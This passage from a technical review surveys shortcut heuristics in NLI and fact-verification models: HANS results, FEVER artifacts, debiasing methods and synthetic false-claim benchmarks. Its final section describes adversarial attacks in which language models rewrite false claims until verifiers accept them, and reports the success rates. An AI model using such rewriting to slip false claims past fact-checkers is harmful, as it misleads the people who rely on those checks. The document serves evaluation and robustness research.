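A program generated the pairs from 30 templates, ten for each rule, with 1,000 pairs per template. A template fixes the grammar and leaves slots for nouns and verbs. McCoy and colleagues also added three controls:

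- Every noun had to be a plausible subject or object for the verbs used with it. They excluded pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because the hypothesis is absurd.
- A verb had to appear at least 50 times in MNLI in each grammatical pattern that the test required. Otherwise a model might fail on "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" only because it had never met "believed" before a clause.
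- Pairs for a broader rule could not also fit a narrower one, so in the lexical overlap pairs the hypothesis as a whole is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because neutral and contradiction were often hard to distinguish. When a verifier labels a non-entailed pair as entailed, the error is a false acceptance. The opposite error is a false alarm.

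McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI. One ignored word order, one processed words in sequence, one used grammatical trees, and the fourth was BERT, then among the best available. All four did well on MNLI's own test and correctly labeled almost every entailed HANS pair. On the non-entailed pairs, most accuracy scores were below 10%, while guessing would give 50%.

BERT did best on lexical overlap, but its results varied with sentence structure. It rejected 39% of the non-entailed pairs built on "and", such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" paired with "The actor saw the doctor". It rejected 0% of the subject-object swaps, which are the simplest kind of wrong-relation claim.

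People also found HANS harder than MNLI, but made different mistakes from the models. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, with nearly equal scores on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%. If people had relied on the overlap rules, they would have done much worse on the non-entailed half.

### Similar scores can hide different rules

A single BERT model's poor result might be due to chance. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the classifier's random starting weights and the order of the training pairs. The models all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

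So a developer who compares two verifiers by their MNLI scores learns almost nothing about how they handle swapped roles. One could accept a third of such claims and the other all of them. The original 0% also underestimated BERT, but the average run still accepted about four swaps in five. McCoy, Min and Linzen attribute the spread to the training data, which many different rules fit about equally well, so small chance differences in training determine which rule a model learns.

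### Is the data or the model to blame?

BERT might fail on swaps because it never learned to tell subjects from objects, or because training on MNLI rarely required that knowledge. Other tests had already shown that BERT could match verbs to their subjects, which suggests the problem was the data. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested this by adding 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to the training set. BERT then did very well on HANS, but it might have just learned the templates. When they left some templates out of training and tested on those, the results were mixed. In one case BERT labeled every true passive pair false, perhaps because the only passives left among the added pairs were false.

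Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) designed a cleaner test in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*. They reasoned that if BERT already had the grammatical knowledge, a few examples of one construction should be enough to make it apply that knowledge to others. Otherwise, it would need many examples of each.

Their best method took a hypothesis from MNLI, used it as a new premise, and swapped its subject and object to make a false hypothesis. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became the premise for "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They did this with 101, 405 or 1,215 sentences and added the pairs to the training set. The table shows the share of non-entailed HANS pairs that BERT correctly rejected for each grammatical construction.

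| Construction | Example | 2019 model | 100 runs: range (mean) | With 1,215 swaps added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 0–66% (19%) | 100% |
| Preposition | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 25% | 4–76% (41%) | 89% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 18% | 9–67% (33%) | 83% |
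| "And" | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 39% | 12–72% (45%) | 81% |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 0–4% (1%) | 13% |

BERT scored 100% on swaps when 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of the training set, were added to its training data, and 53% when 101 were added. It also improved on constructions that the added pairs didn't contain, which suggests that BERT already had the grammatical knowledge but training on MNLI had not led it to use that knowledge. Adding pairs of randomly shuffled words brought no such improvement, so BERT needed examples that showed how word order changes meaning.

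The passives are an exception. With 1,215 swaps added, BERT accepted 67% of the true passive pairs but 87% of the false ones, so it still wasn't distinguishing who did what. This matters for verifiers, because news reports often say that one company "was sued by" another. The improvement on the subsequence rule was also small, from 5% to 23%. For these cases, BERT may have lacked the necessary knowledge or needed training examples of the same kind.

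The swaps did not change MNLI accuracy. Across all the lexical overlap pairs in HANS, they lowered the false acceptance rate from 72% to 27% but raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 23%. Balanced accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. With a mixture of 405 swapped and passive pairs, the false acceptance rate was 36% and the false alarm rate was only 8%. A developer who fixes the overlap problem with swaps therefore needs to check how many true claims the new verifier rejects, because this increase would not be visible in an MNLI score.

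Some of the new labels were also wrong. If the buyer met the seller, then the seller met the buyer, but the method would label that pair non-entailed. Swapping the companies in "Orrin Power merged with Tellwood Solar" would cause the same problem, so anyone using this method on company news would need to filter out verbs like these.

### Debiasing BERT and RoBERTa in 2026

Newer work shows that pretraining matters too. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI without any correction, BERT rejected 9.5% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and RoBERTa rejected 80.5%. The two models had the same fine-tuning data, so MNLI alone can't explain BERT's failure. RoBERTa was much weaker on the other two rules, with 30% on subsequences and 41% on constituents.

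UNMASK searches for shortcuts without being told which ones to expect. A language model proposes surface patterns as short pieces of code, such as a test for shared words, and statistical checks filter out those that don't predict a label. The system then edits the remaining patterns out of examples to see whether the tested model's answers change. On MNLI, it rediscovered both the overlap and negation shortcuts.

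Ravuru and Srivastava then tried several ways to stop models from relying on these patterns. The most successful on HANS was a version of product of experts, which trains the main model alongside a small one that receives only the shortcut patterns. Training multiplies the two models' probabilities, so the main model gains little by repeating the small one's predictions. Their version also gives extra weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, such as high overlap without entailment.

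| Non-entailed HANS pairs rejected | BERT before | BERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Subsequence | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Constituent | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |

This leaves a false acceptance rate on lexical overlap of 44.5% for BERT and 9.8% for RoBERTa. The BERT figure is uncertain because the three training runs it averages had a standard deviation of 18.5 points. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stayed within 1.2 points of the original.

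The method's effect on true pairs is less clear. The paper reports that nearly all the methods kept accuracy on entailed HANS pairs above 97%. But its overall HANS scores, which average the two halves, imply about 93% for the corrected BERT and 95% for the corrected RoBERTa. That would raise their false alarm rates from roughly 1% and 2% to about 7% and 5%. The increase is still smaller than the one the 1,215 swaps caused in BERT, although the corrected BERT also rejected fewer of the false pairs.

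*Peel, Don't Whack*, a 2026 study of shortcut removal, suggests that a language model given general instructions will produce few, if any, of the missing examples. The study's rewriting model raised word overlap when told to, but at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were full-overlap pairs without entailment. A program that swaps subjects and objects is a more dependable source.

### Large language models on the same test

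A large language model can label a pair from a prompt, without fine-tuning on MNLI. The most detailed HANS results for prompted models date from 2024 and cover models that are now old. Yuan and colleagues gave each model HANS pairs with instructions only, with three solved MNLI examples, and with three examples that included step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the share of non-entailed lexical overlap pairs that each model rejected.

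| Model | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 92.9% | 64.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8% | 38.7% | 75.3% |
| LLaMA2-Chat-70B | 40.7% | 3.6% | 66.2% |

GPT-4 nearly solved the lexical overlap part of HANS, wrongly accepting only 3.3% of the false pairs when it had no examples. It was less reliable on the other rules, rejecting 73.5% of the false subsequence pairs and 80% of the false constituent pairs. LLaMA2-Chat-70B did far worse after receiving three random MNLI pairs as examples. It accepted every true overlap pair and 96.4% of the false ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Three random MNLI pairs would almost never include one that breaks the overlap rule, so the examples almost certainly did not show the model that the rule can fail.

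In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues found that examples had the opposite effect. They tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Most scored poorly without examples but improved greatly with one solved example, and larger models generally did better. The studies differ in the kind of model, and probably in the examples too, since Madaan and colleagues took theirs from the benchmarks' own data. They also found almost no HANS text in the training data of two models they built themselves, so memorised test items are unlikely to explain those models' scores. The same conclusion can't be drawn for GPT-4, because they could not check its training data.

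Fine-tuning can still teach a large model the overlap rule. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on MNLI and then trained it further on generated pairs. Ordinary generated pairs didn't consistently make it worse on HANS, as they had expected. But when they selected pairs so that every entailment had full word overlap and no other pair did, accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. A developer who fine-tunes a language model into a verifier can therefore introduce this error, even if the original model was good at the task.

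No HANS scores seem to be available for the leading models of 2026. Given GPT-4's results, they probably handle plain subject-object swaps well, so longer or less direct sentences would be a better test.

Other work from 2025 helps explain why shared words can still affect larger models. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined four models and found that some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, reliably tracked who did what to whom. But this information influenced the models' overall sentence representations less than it influences people's. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, including the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, usually did better on metaphor inference when the two sentences shared more words. Scores also tended to be lower for longer sentences, so overlap may not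 be the only cause. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) suggests that even replacing the words with graphs of their meaning may not help, because a model could learn to match the graphs' labels instead.

### From doctors and judges to named companies

In HANS, a lawyer can visit a doctor as easily as a doctor can visit a lawyer, so only the sentence itself shows which happened. This makes HANS a good test of grammar but unlike most fact checking, which involves real names. A model may have learned in training which company sued the other, or that one direction is more likely, and either could help or mislead it. A high HANS score therefore doesn't guarantee that a verifier will follow the evidence when it conflicts with what the model learned in training.

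HANS also covers only some wrong-relation claims. It tests swaps like "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power", but it has no templates with competing dates, so it doesn't test claims like "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in June 2022", which also uses only words from the source. It excludes "Orrin Power acquired Tellwood Solar" because "acquired" is a new word, although the names alone give the claim high overlap. Since each premise is one short sentence, HANS can't show whether a verifier would confuse companies mentioned in different parts of a long article.

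Some evidence suggests that the same error affects names in ordinary text. In one MNLI premise, a character called Ca'daan leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the horses, so he borrows Whitebelly and keeps his word to Gray Cloud. All 100 of the BERT models that McCoy, Min and Linzen trained got this pair wrong. This is one example, which they chose from 526 pairs that every model got wrong, so it can't provide an error rate for names. Measuring that rate requires many such pairs, which PAWS, a dataset of sentences with swapped words and names, was designed to supply.

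## Artifacts in fact-checking datasets

Developers also train verifiers on claims that people wrote for fact checking, which contain real names and come with evidence from an encyclopedia. These datasets have artifacts, which are patterns that predict the label without being a reason for it. FEVER has two easily confused artifacts. Some of its claims contain words that predict the label regardless of the evidence, and its supported claims share more words with their evidence than its other claims do. Fixing one artifact can leave the other in place.

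### How annotators wrote FEVER's claims

A team of 50 annotators produced the 185,445 claims in two stages. In the first, an annotator received a sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and wrote short claims about the page's subject, each containing one fact. The annotator then altered these claims in up to six ways, which Thorne and colleagues illustrated with the claim "Barack Obama toured the UK". In the second stage, annotators who knew the page but not the source sentence labelled each claim and selected the evidence for it.

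| Alteration | Example | Effect on the names |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | President Obama visited some places in the United Kingdom. | Keeps both |
| Negate | Obama has never been to the UK before. | Keeps both |
| Substitute something similar | Barack Obama visited France. | Replaces the UK |
| Substitute something dissimilar | Barack Obama attended the White House Correspondents' Dinner. | Replaces the UK |
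| Make more specific | Barack Obama made a state visit to London. | Replaces the UK with a place inside it |
| Make more general | Barack Obama visited a country in the EU. | Replaces the UK with a group it belonged to |

Annotators could also substitute only the verb, which would make the predicate wrong while keeping both names, but both substitution examples they received change the object. None of the six alterations swaps the subject and the object.

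This mix gives a model an easy strategy. Negation usually makes a true claim false and often adds a negative word. Substitution often makes a claim false or impossible to check, and it tends to add a name that the evidence lacks. A model can therefore accept any claim that has no negative word and no name missing from the evidence. "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" has neither, so the model would accept it. The training set also favours acceptance, since 55% of its claims are supported and only 20% are refuted.

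Word overlap is a real but fairly weak cue that evidence supports a claim. *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average word overlap between claim and evidence in FEVER is 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for those without enough information. The ten-point difference between supported and refuted claims can bias a model towards "supported", but it isn't enough by itself to separate true claims from false ones.

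### Wording that gives away the label

The simplest test for the first artifact is to withhold the evidence from the model. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), BERT received only the claims and still labeled 61.7% of them correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three labels. NSMN, a leading FEVER system at the time, scored 69.7% with the evidence.

BERT might have memorized some of the facts, because its pretraining text included Wikipedia. The researchers therefore trained an older kind of classifier with random initial word vectors, so it had no prior knowledge. It scored 54.1%, and pretrained vectors raised this only to 57.3%. Most of the advantage over guessing seems to come from the wording.

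To find the phrases responsible, they ranked pairs of words by local mutual information:

LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log(p(l | w) ÷ p(l))

Here p(w, l) is how often phrase w and label l occur together, p(l | w) is the label's share among occurrences of the phrase, and p(l) is the label's share overall. A phrase must be both common and predictive to score highly. The top phrases for refuted claims were mostly negative. In the training set, "did not" appeared with the refuted label 83% of the time, "refused to" 87%, "failed to" 88% and "yet to" 90%.

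Thorne and colleagues had anticipated part of this problem. Most annotators in their trials had trouble negating a claim without adding "not", so the final interface highlighted the word to discourage its use. Some annotators may have turned to "failed to" and "yet to" instead, which a model can learn just as easily.

SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human-written negations, has the same artifact as FEVER. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports that claim-only models also do well above chance on it. Models trained on automatically generated claims instead scored much closer to chance.

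### One pair becomes four

*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* also introduced the Symmetric test set, in which a claim's wording alone does not help predict its label. For each original pair of claim and evidence, a person writes a second pair that has the same label but describes a contrary fact. Matching each claim with the other pair's evidence then gives the opposite label.

| | Evidence A: he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles | Evidence B: he was born in Havana and never left the country |
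|---|---|---|
| Claim A: he stayed in Cuba his whole life | Refuted (the original pair) | Supported |
| Claim B: he moved from Cuba to California at 15 | Supported | Refuted |

A model that reads only the claim has to give claim A the same label in both columns, so it labels claim A correctly exactly once. The same is true of claim B, so the model's accuracy over the four pairs is 50%. A model that reads only the evidence also gets 50%.

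The researchers expanded 239 pairs into 956 in this way. They also tried to correct the training data by giving more weight to examples that break a pattern, such as a supported claim containing "did not". After this reweighting, "did not" appeared with the label "refuted" only 35% of the time. The table shows accuracy on supported and refuted claims before and after reweighting. ESIM is an older neural network than BERT.

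| Model | FEVER | Symmetric | FEVER, reweighted | Symmetric, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8% | 58.7% | not tested | not tested |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% | 76.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% | 84.6% | 61.6% |

Reweighting recovered little more than three points, and it lowered ESIM's score on FEVER by nearly five points. Better pretraining helped more. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) later tested two sizes of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*. After training on FEVER alone, the two models scored 81.2% and 87.1% on the Symmetric set.

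The set balances each sentence separately, but not how well the claim and evidence match. Suppose claim A is that Tellwood Solar's only factory is in Leeds and evidence A puts it in Hull, while claim B puts it in Hull and evidence B in Leeds. The two supported pairs (claim A with evidence B, and claim B with evidence A) have an entity overlap of 2/2, and the two refuted pairs have 1/2. A verifier that accepts any pair with full overlap would get all four right.

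The verifier would do worse if the claims were "Orrin Power owns Tellwood Solar" and "Tellwood Solar owns Orrin Power", with evidence reversed in the same way. All four pairs would have full overlap, and the verifier would get two right. So the Symmetric set removes cues from single names, such as a company that appears mostly in false claims, but it removes entity overlap as a cue only where the new sentences reuse the old names. The paper doesn't report how often they do.

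### Evidence that changes while the names stay

Schuster and colleagues found a large supply of contrasting evidence in Wikipedia's edit history. When an editor updates a fact, the old and new sentences are often nearly identical. One edit changed the number of Prius cars sold from 4.7 million to 5.264 million, so the new sentence supports the claim that Prius had sold more than 5 million, and the old one refutes it. Their dataset, VitaminC, has about 489,000 claim-evidence pairs, a third of which come from rewritten FEVER evidence.

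Many of these edits leave every name in place, so entity overlap can't show which version supports the claim. When Schuster and colleagues gave a FEVER-trained ALBERT new evidence that reversed the correct verdict, the model changed its answer in only 56% of cases. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this rate to 86% and lowered accuracy on FEVER by less than a percentage point. A model given only the claim scored 50% on the real edits, the same as always answering "supported".

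VitaminC does not eliminate the overlap artifact. Annotators were told to avoid copying phrases from the evidence, but supported claims still share slightly more word pairs with the evidence than refuted claims do. The dataset also covers some relations much better than others. In a sample of 100 claims from real edits, 48% were about quantities and 23% about entities.

A model trained to detect one kind of change may not detect another. Schuster and colleagues tested whether a model trained on the word swaps in PAWS could identify which Wikipedia edits changed a fact. It did barely better than a program that measured how much text had changed. Training on the number changes in VitaminC might prepare a model just as poorly for role swaps.

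### Mistakes that real questions contain

*FAVIQ* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2022) bases its false claims on confusions that ordinary people could have. The claims come mainly from ambiguous questions that people had typed into Google. For example, "When was the first 'Fast and Furious' film created?" has two answers, because the film was shot in 2000 and released in 2001. Swapping the years gives two false claims, that the film was shot in 2001 and that it was released in 2000. The evidence contains both years, so the false claims have the same entity overlap with it as the true ones.

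FAVIQ has 188,000 claims, many of them made by pairing an ordinary question with a wrong answer from a question-answering program. A model given only the claim scored 79% on a two-label version of FEVER but 51.3% on FAVIQ's ambiguous-question claims. With retrieved evidence, the best model reached 64.9%, while people scored 92.7%. Some of that gap comes from failed retrieval rather than misjudged relations, since retrieval had failed in 38% of the 50 errors that Park and colleagues examined.

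The choice of training set also affected accuracy on claims from Snopes, a fact-checking website. A model trained on FEVER labelled 61.6% of them correctly, barely more than the 60.1% achieved by always choosing the more common label. A model trained on FAVIQ labelled 68.2% correctly.

### Deleting the decisive words

Another way to test a verifier is to keep the claim and remove part of the evidence. Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer, a dataset whose claims need facts from several Wikipedia pages. They took claims that all three models had labelled correctly, deleted a sentence or an optional phrase from the evidence, and asked people whether enough remained to reach a verdict.

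One FEVER claim was that Celine Dion's album *Unison* was originally released by Atlantic Records. After the deletion, the evidence gave only the album's original release date, not its record company, but BERT still classified the claim as "supported".

Atanasova and colleagues chose 1,000 cases in which all three models classified the shortened evidence as sufficient, but people found it insufficient in 430 of them (43%). The models were wrong more often when whole sentences were missing (275 of 400 cases) than when phrases were missing (155 of 600). They detected a missing date 63% of the time and a missing adverbial modifier only 21% of the time. The 43% isn't a false acceptance rate, because the sample included only cases where the models agreed, and some of their verdicts were "refuted".

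Claim wording explains few of these errors on FEVER and VitaminC. When given a claim without any evidence, models trained on those datasets gave a verdict in fewer than 4% of cases. Overlap between the claim and the remaining text is a plausible cause, but a second experiment limits how much overlap can explain.

In one experiment, Atanasova and colleagues replaced each claim's evidence with the evidence from another claim that shared the most words with it. The right answer was always "not enough information". Models trained on FEVER gave it in 82% to 85% of cases, those trained on HoVer in 79% to 98%, and those trained on VitaminC in 70% to 81%. Models that relied only on shared words would have done much worse. These figures come from models without extra training on incomplete evidence, although Atanasova and colleagues credit that training for the result.

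The two results are compatible because evidence borrowed from another claim is often about a different subject, while the deletions keep the subject and remove some information about it. These models may detect a change of subject better than a missing relation, though neither experiment controlled which names stayed in the text.

Extra training on examples with deleted information, labelled "not enough information", improved BERT's results. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 59.5 to 67.2 on the FEVER part of the deletion test. Its score on ordinary FEVER claims also rose slightly, from 87.2 to 87.9.

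FEVER contains no evidence for its "not enough information" claims, so developers have to supply some. Thorne and colleagues tried random Wikipedia sentences and sentences from the page closest to the claim. Accuracy was higher with random sentences when the model received hand-picked evidence (88.0% against 80.8%). It was lower with random sentences in the full system, which also had to find the evidence (23.5% against 32.6%), because the model misclassified related but uninformative sentences as support or refutation.

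Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, measured this effect on SciFact. They trained DeBERTa with different kinds of insufficient evidence and tested it on 54 cases where people had confirmed that the evidence was related to the claim but didn't settle it. The false acceptance rate was 57% after training on random evidence and 14% after training on insufficient evidence with high word overlap. With so few cases, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference is large.

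### Replacing names with placeholders

Names can also become cues to a statement's label. Suntwal, Paul and colleagues (2019), in *On the Importance of Delexicalization for Fact Verification*, noticed that 31 of 34 statements containing "American Author" had the same label. Their remedy, delexicalisation, replaces each name with its type, a number and a letter, which is c if the name appears in the claim and e if it appears only in the evidence.

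| | Original | Delexicalised |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power. | organization-c1 sued organization-c2. |
| Evidence | In March 2021 Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in Leeds. | In date-e1 organization-c2 sued organization-c1 in location-e1. |

The placeholders stop a model from using anything it has memorised about either company, but their order still shows who sued whom. The model can also still count matching names, and the placeholders make this easier.

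Suntwal and colleagues trained a model on FEVER and tested it on the Fake News Challenge, which pairs headlines with news articles. Replacing names with numbered placeholders raised the model's score on the challenge's own metric from 48.9% to 53.6%, while placeholders without numbers lowered it to 46.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing the model which names match. This could strengthen the overlap shortcut, but neither dataset isolates the wrong-relation claims needed to test that.

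In the opposite direction, the best version, which also replaced common nouns, verbs and other words with broad categories, raised accuracy on FEVER by 10.6 points, to 51.8%. Replacing verbs this way could make relation errors harder to catch, because two different verbs can fall into the same category. This version also lowered the accuracy of a model trained and tested on FEVER from 83.4% to 75.3%, while replacing only names with placeholders lowered it to 82.3%.

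Replacing names with placeholders discards information that a verifier may need. *Data and Model Distillation as a Solution for Domain-transferable Fact Verification* (Mithun, Suntwal and Surdeanu, 2021) gives the example of replacing "China" with "COUNTRY", which hides the fact that the text is about Asia. The software that finds names also makes mistakes. In one of Suntwal and colleagues' examples, it tagged "Airbus A380" in the claim but missed "A380" in the evidence, so the two no longer matched.

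With BERT, delexicalisation alone made transfer worse. Accuracy fell from 68.9% to 54.3% when Mithun and colleagues trained on FEVER and tested on the Fake News Challenge, and from 73.2% to 63.0% the other way round. They then trained a "student" model on the placeholder text, with a penalty when its predictions differed from those of a "teacher" model given the original text. This raised the two results to 73.1% and 74.6%, but accuracy on FEVER itself was 89.4%, compared with 94.2% for ordinary BERT. About 73% of all pairs in the Fake News Challenge are unrelated, so labelling every pair "unrelated" would be about as accurate as the 73.1% result.

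### What carries over to large language models

A language model that judges claims from a prompt doesn't need to learn FEVER's giveaway phrases, so its claim-only score reflects what it remembers from training as well as the dataset's wording. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) asked Llama 3.1 to judge claims without evidence, and it reached a verdict on about half of them from what it had learned in training. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), a frontier model scored lower with retrieved evidence than with the claim alone.

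Newer datasets give systems less opportunity to rely on matching words. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* measured overlap as the number of words shared by claim and evidence, divided by the number of different words in both combined. The average was 0.122 on Climate-FEVER, 0.093 on AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, and 0.047 on ClimateCheck. These values aren't comparable with FEVER's 69%, which comes from a different measure. Even when word overlap is low, a claim can share all its names with the evidence.

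The older datasets are still in use. *R2VC* (2026) describes a new verifier trained on VitaminC and tested mainly on FEVER. As with the overlap rule in NLI, fine-tuning can teach a language model the shortcuts in a fact-checking dataset. Qiu and colleagues showed this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With prompting alone, it recognised 96% of their 54 insufficient cases, partly because it chose "not enough information" too often. After they fine-tuned it on data in which every "not enough information" claim came with a fixed placeholder instead of real evidence, it recognised only 1%. When the fine-tuning data included related but insufficient evidence, it recognised 86% and became better at telling the three labels apart.

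## Building false claims that keep the names, and which ones verifiers catch

Few ordinary test sets contain enough claims that state the wrong relation between entities to show how often a verifier accepts them. Researchers therefore make such claims by taking a true statement, keeping the names and changing the relation between them. Flawed edits make the resulting score unreliable. If an edited claim is still true, a verifier is marked wrong for correctly accepting it, and if the edit reads oddly, a verifier can reject the claim without checking the source.

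### Ways to plant an error

The simplest method is to reorder words. Google researchers built PAWS by swapping words and names within sentences and asking people whether each new sentence meant the same as the old one. But paraphrase is a stricter standard than support. "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar" isn't a paraphrase of the source sentence, because it leaves out the date and the invoices, even though the source supports it.

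FactCC, a 2020 verifier for summaries, was trained on errors that a program made by rule, such as replacing a name, number or date with another from the same article. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, credit it with pioneering this kind of training. Rules take little effort to apply, and the developer knows what each rule changed, but they produce only the errors somebody thought to program.

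People can instead target a system's weak points, as teams did in FEVER 2.0, a 2019 competition, by submitting claims designed to make fact-checking systems fail. One team used GPT-2, an early language model, to blend facts from several sources. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) reports that systems could label such claims correctly and still score zero because they had not found the evidence that the competition also required. A low score on these claims can therefore come from failing to find evidence as well as from misreading a relation.

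Newer tests leave the editing to a large language model and record the type of each error. *HalluVerse25* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin, 2025) used GPT-4 to change one thing in each of several thousand biographical sentences in English, Arabic and Turkish. The change could affect an entity, a relation or the whole sentence. *InFi-Check* (Bai, Si and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to plant errors in summaries of news and Wikipedia articles, following nine strategies based on FRANK's categories. One strategy merges two sentences so that a single subject performs both actions. Another reverses the order of two events or swaps cause and effect.

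| Method | Claim about the source sentence |
|---|---|
| Word scrambling, as in PAWS | Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power in March 2021. |
| Rule-based swap, as in FactCC | Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in June 2022. |
| Claim written to defeat a system, as in FEVER 2.0 | The company that Orrin Power sued closed its factory in Leeds. |
| Relation edit, as in HalluVerse25 | Orrin Power advised Tellwood Solar in March 2021. |
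| Merged sentences, as in InFi-Check | Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar and closed a factory in Hull. |
| Reversed link, as in InFi-Check | After Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull, Orrin Power sued it. |

All six claims have an entity overlap of 1, and the source supports none of them. MontageLie, a benchmark covered later, extends the idea in the last row to whole passages.

### When the edit goes wrong

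The instructions for HalluVerse25 show how easily an edit can fail to produce the intended error. They illustrate entity errors for GPT-4 with three supposedly true sentences, each paired with a false version. But one of the "true" sentences gives Marie Curie two Nobel Prizes in Chemistry, and another has Neil Armstrong landing on Mars. An example of a relation error changes "awarded the Nobel Prize for his groundbreaking work" to "by his groundbreaking work", which reads more like a grammatical mistake than a different claim.

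Two native speakers of each language then checked the results and discarded pairs that contained no error or were ungrammatical. At five sentences per biography, the 324 English biographies should have produced 1,620 pairs, and 1,310 were left after the check. Some doubtful pairs remain, such as a published example of a relation error that reads "After the war's tide decisively turned with Japan", where the original had "against".

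Bai and colleagues asked experts to check 100 of their training examples. The experts found a problem in 22, mostly in the unedited summary or the listed evidence. In three, the source supported a claim that the dataset labelled false. For the test set, the researchers had GPT-4.1 discard doubtful items, which left 519. People who checked 140 of these disputed two labels, both on claims marked as error-free. The filter may also have removed valid errors that GPT-4.1 could not follow, which would make the test easier.

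Even a valid error can be detected by its style. Gharsallah and colleagues note that BUMP, a set of 889 summary pairs, uses only human-written errors because model-written ones differed systematically from them. But in their own test, two evaluators compared 100 model-written answers with expert-written ones without knowing which was which, and rated 85% of the pairs as ties. The evaluators judged how well each answer fitted its intended level of error, so the result doesn't rule out subtler cues that a trained classifier could pick up.

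To look for such cues, Bai and colleagues trained Longformer, an older and smaller language model, to sort their claims into six error types and "no error". Its average accuracy across the seven labels was 25.7%, against 14.3% for guessing, and they concluded that surface features can't explain their checker's success. But Longformer correctly labelled only 0.4% of the error-free claims, so it had barely learned the task. Withholding the source, as researchers did with FEVER, would test for these cues more directly.

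### AtomEval: checking that the false claim survived

The same problem affects attacks, in which someone rewrites a false claim until a verifier accepts it. Suppose the false claim is "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power in March 2021", and a language model rewrites it as "Tellwood Solar and Orrin Power faced each other in court in March 2021". A verifier is right to accept the new version, but the usual attack success rate counts this as a failure of the verifier.

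Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEval*, count an attack only if the original false statement survives. They split each fact into the four slots used for the running example, and count quantities and negation among the qualifiers, which they call modifiers. The claim above becomes:

(Tellwood Solar, sued, Orrin Power, {March 2021})

The check then has three steps:

1. A trained model extracts the facts from the original claim and from the rewrite.
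2. For each original fact, an NLI model tests whether something in the rewrite entails it, and a set of rules checks that dates, quantities and words such as "only" still match.
3. The rewrite is valid only if every original fact passes.

The courtroom rewrite fails because it no longer specifies who sued whom. "Industry sources confirm that it was Tellwood Solar that took Orrin Power to court in March 2021" passes, since the check allows new wording and added detail. This leads to two different rates:

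raw success rate = (rewrites that the verifier no longer refutes) ÷ (all claims attacked)

valid success rate = (rewrites that the verifier no longer refutes and that keep the original claim) ÷ (all claims attacked)

Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, each rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles. They used the rewrites to attack two verifiers trained on FEVER, one based on BERT and one on Gemma-7B. For each verifier, they used only claims that it had refuted before the rewrite.

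| Rewriter and style | Verifier | Raw success | Valid success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 78.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1, leaving out details | Gemma-7B | 41.1% | 2.1% |
| Mistral-7B, informal wording | Gemma-7B | 40.5% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B, complex sentences | BERT | 90.0% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, complex sentences | BERT | 57.1% | 51.7% |

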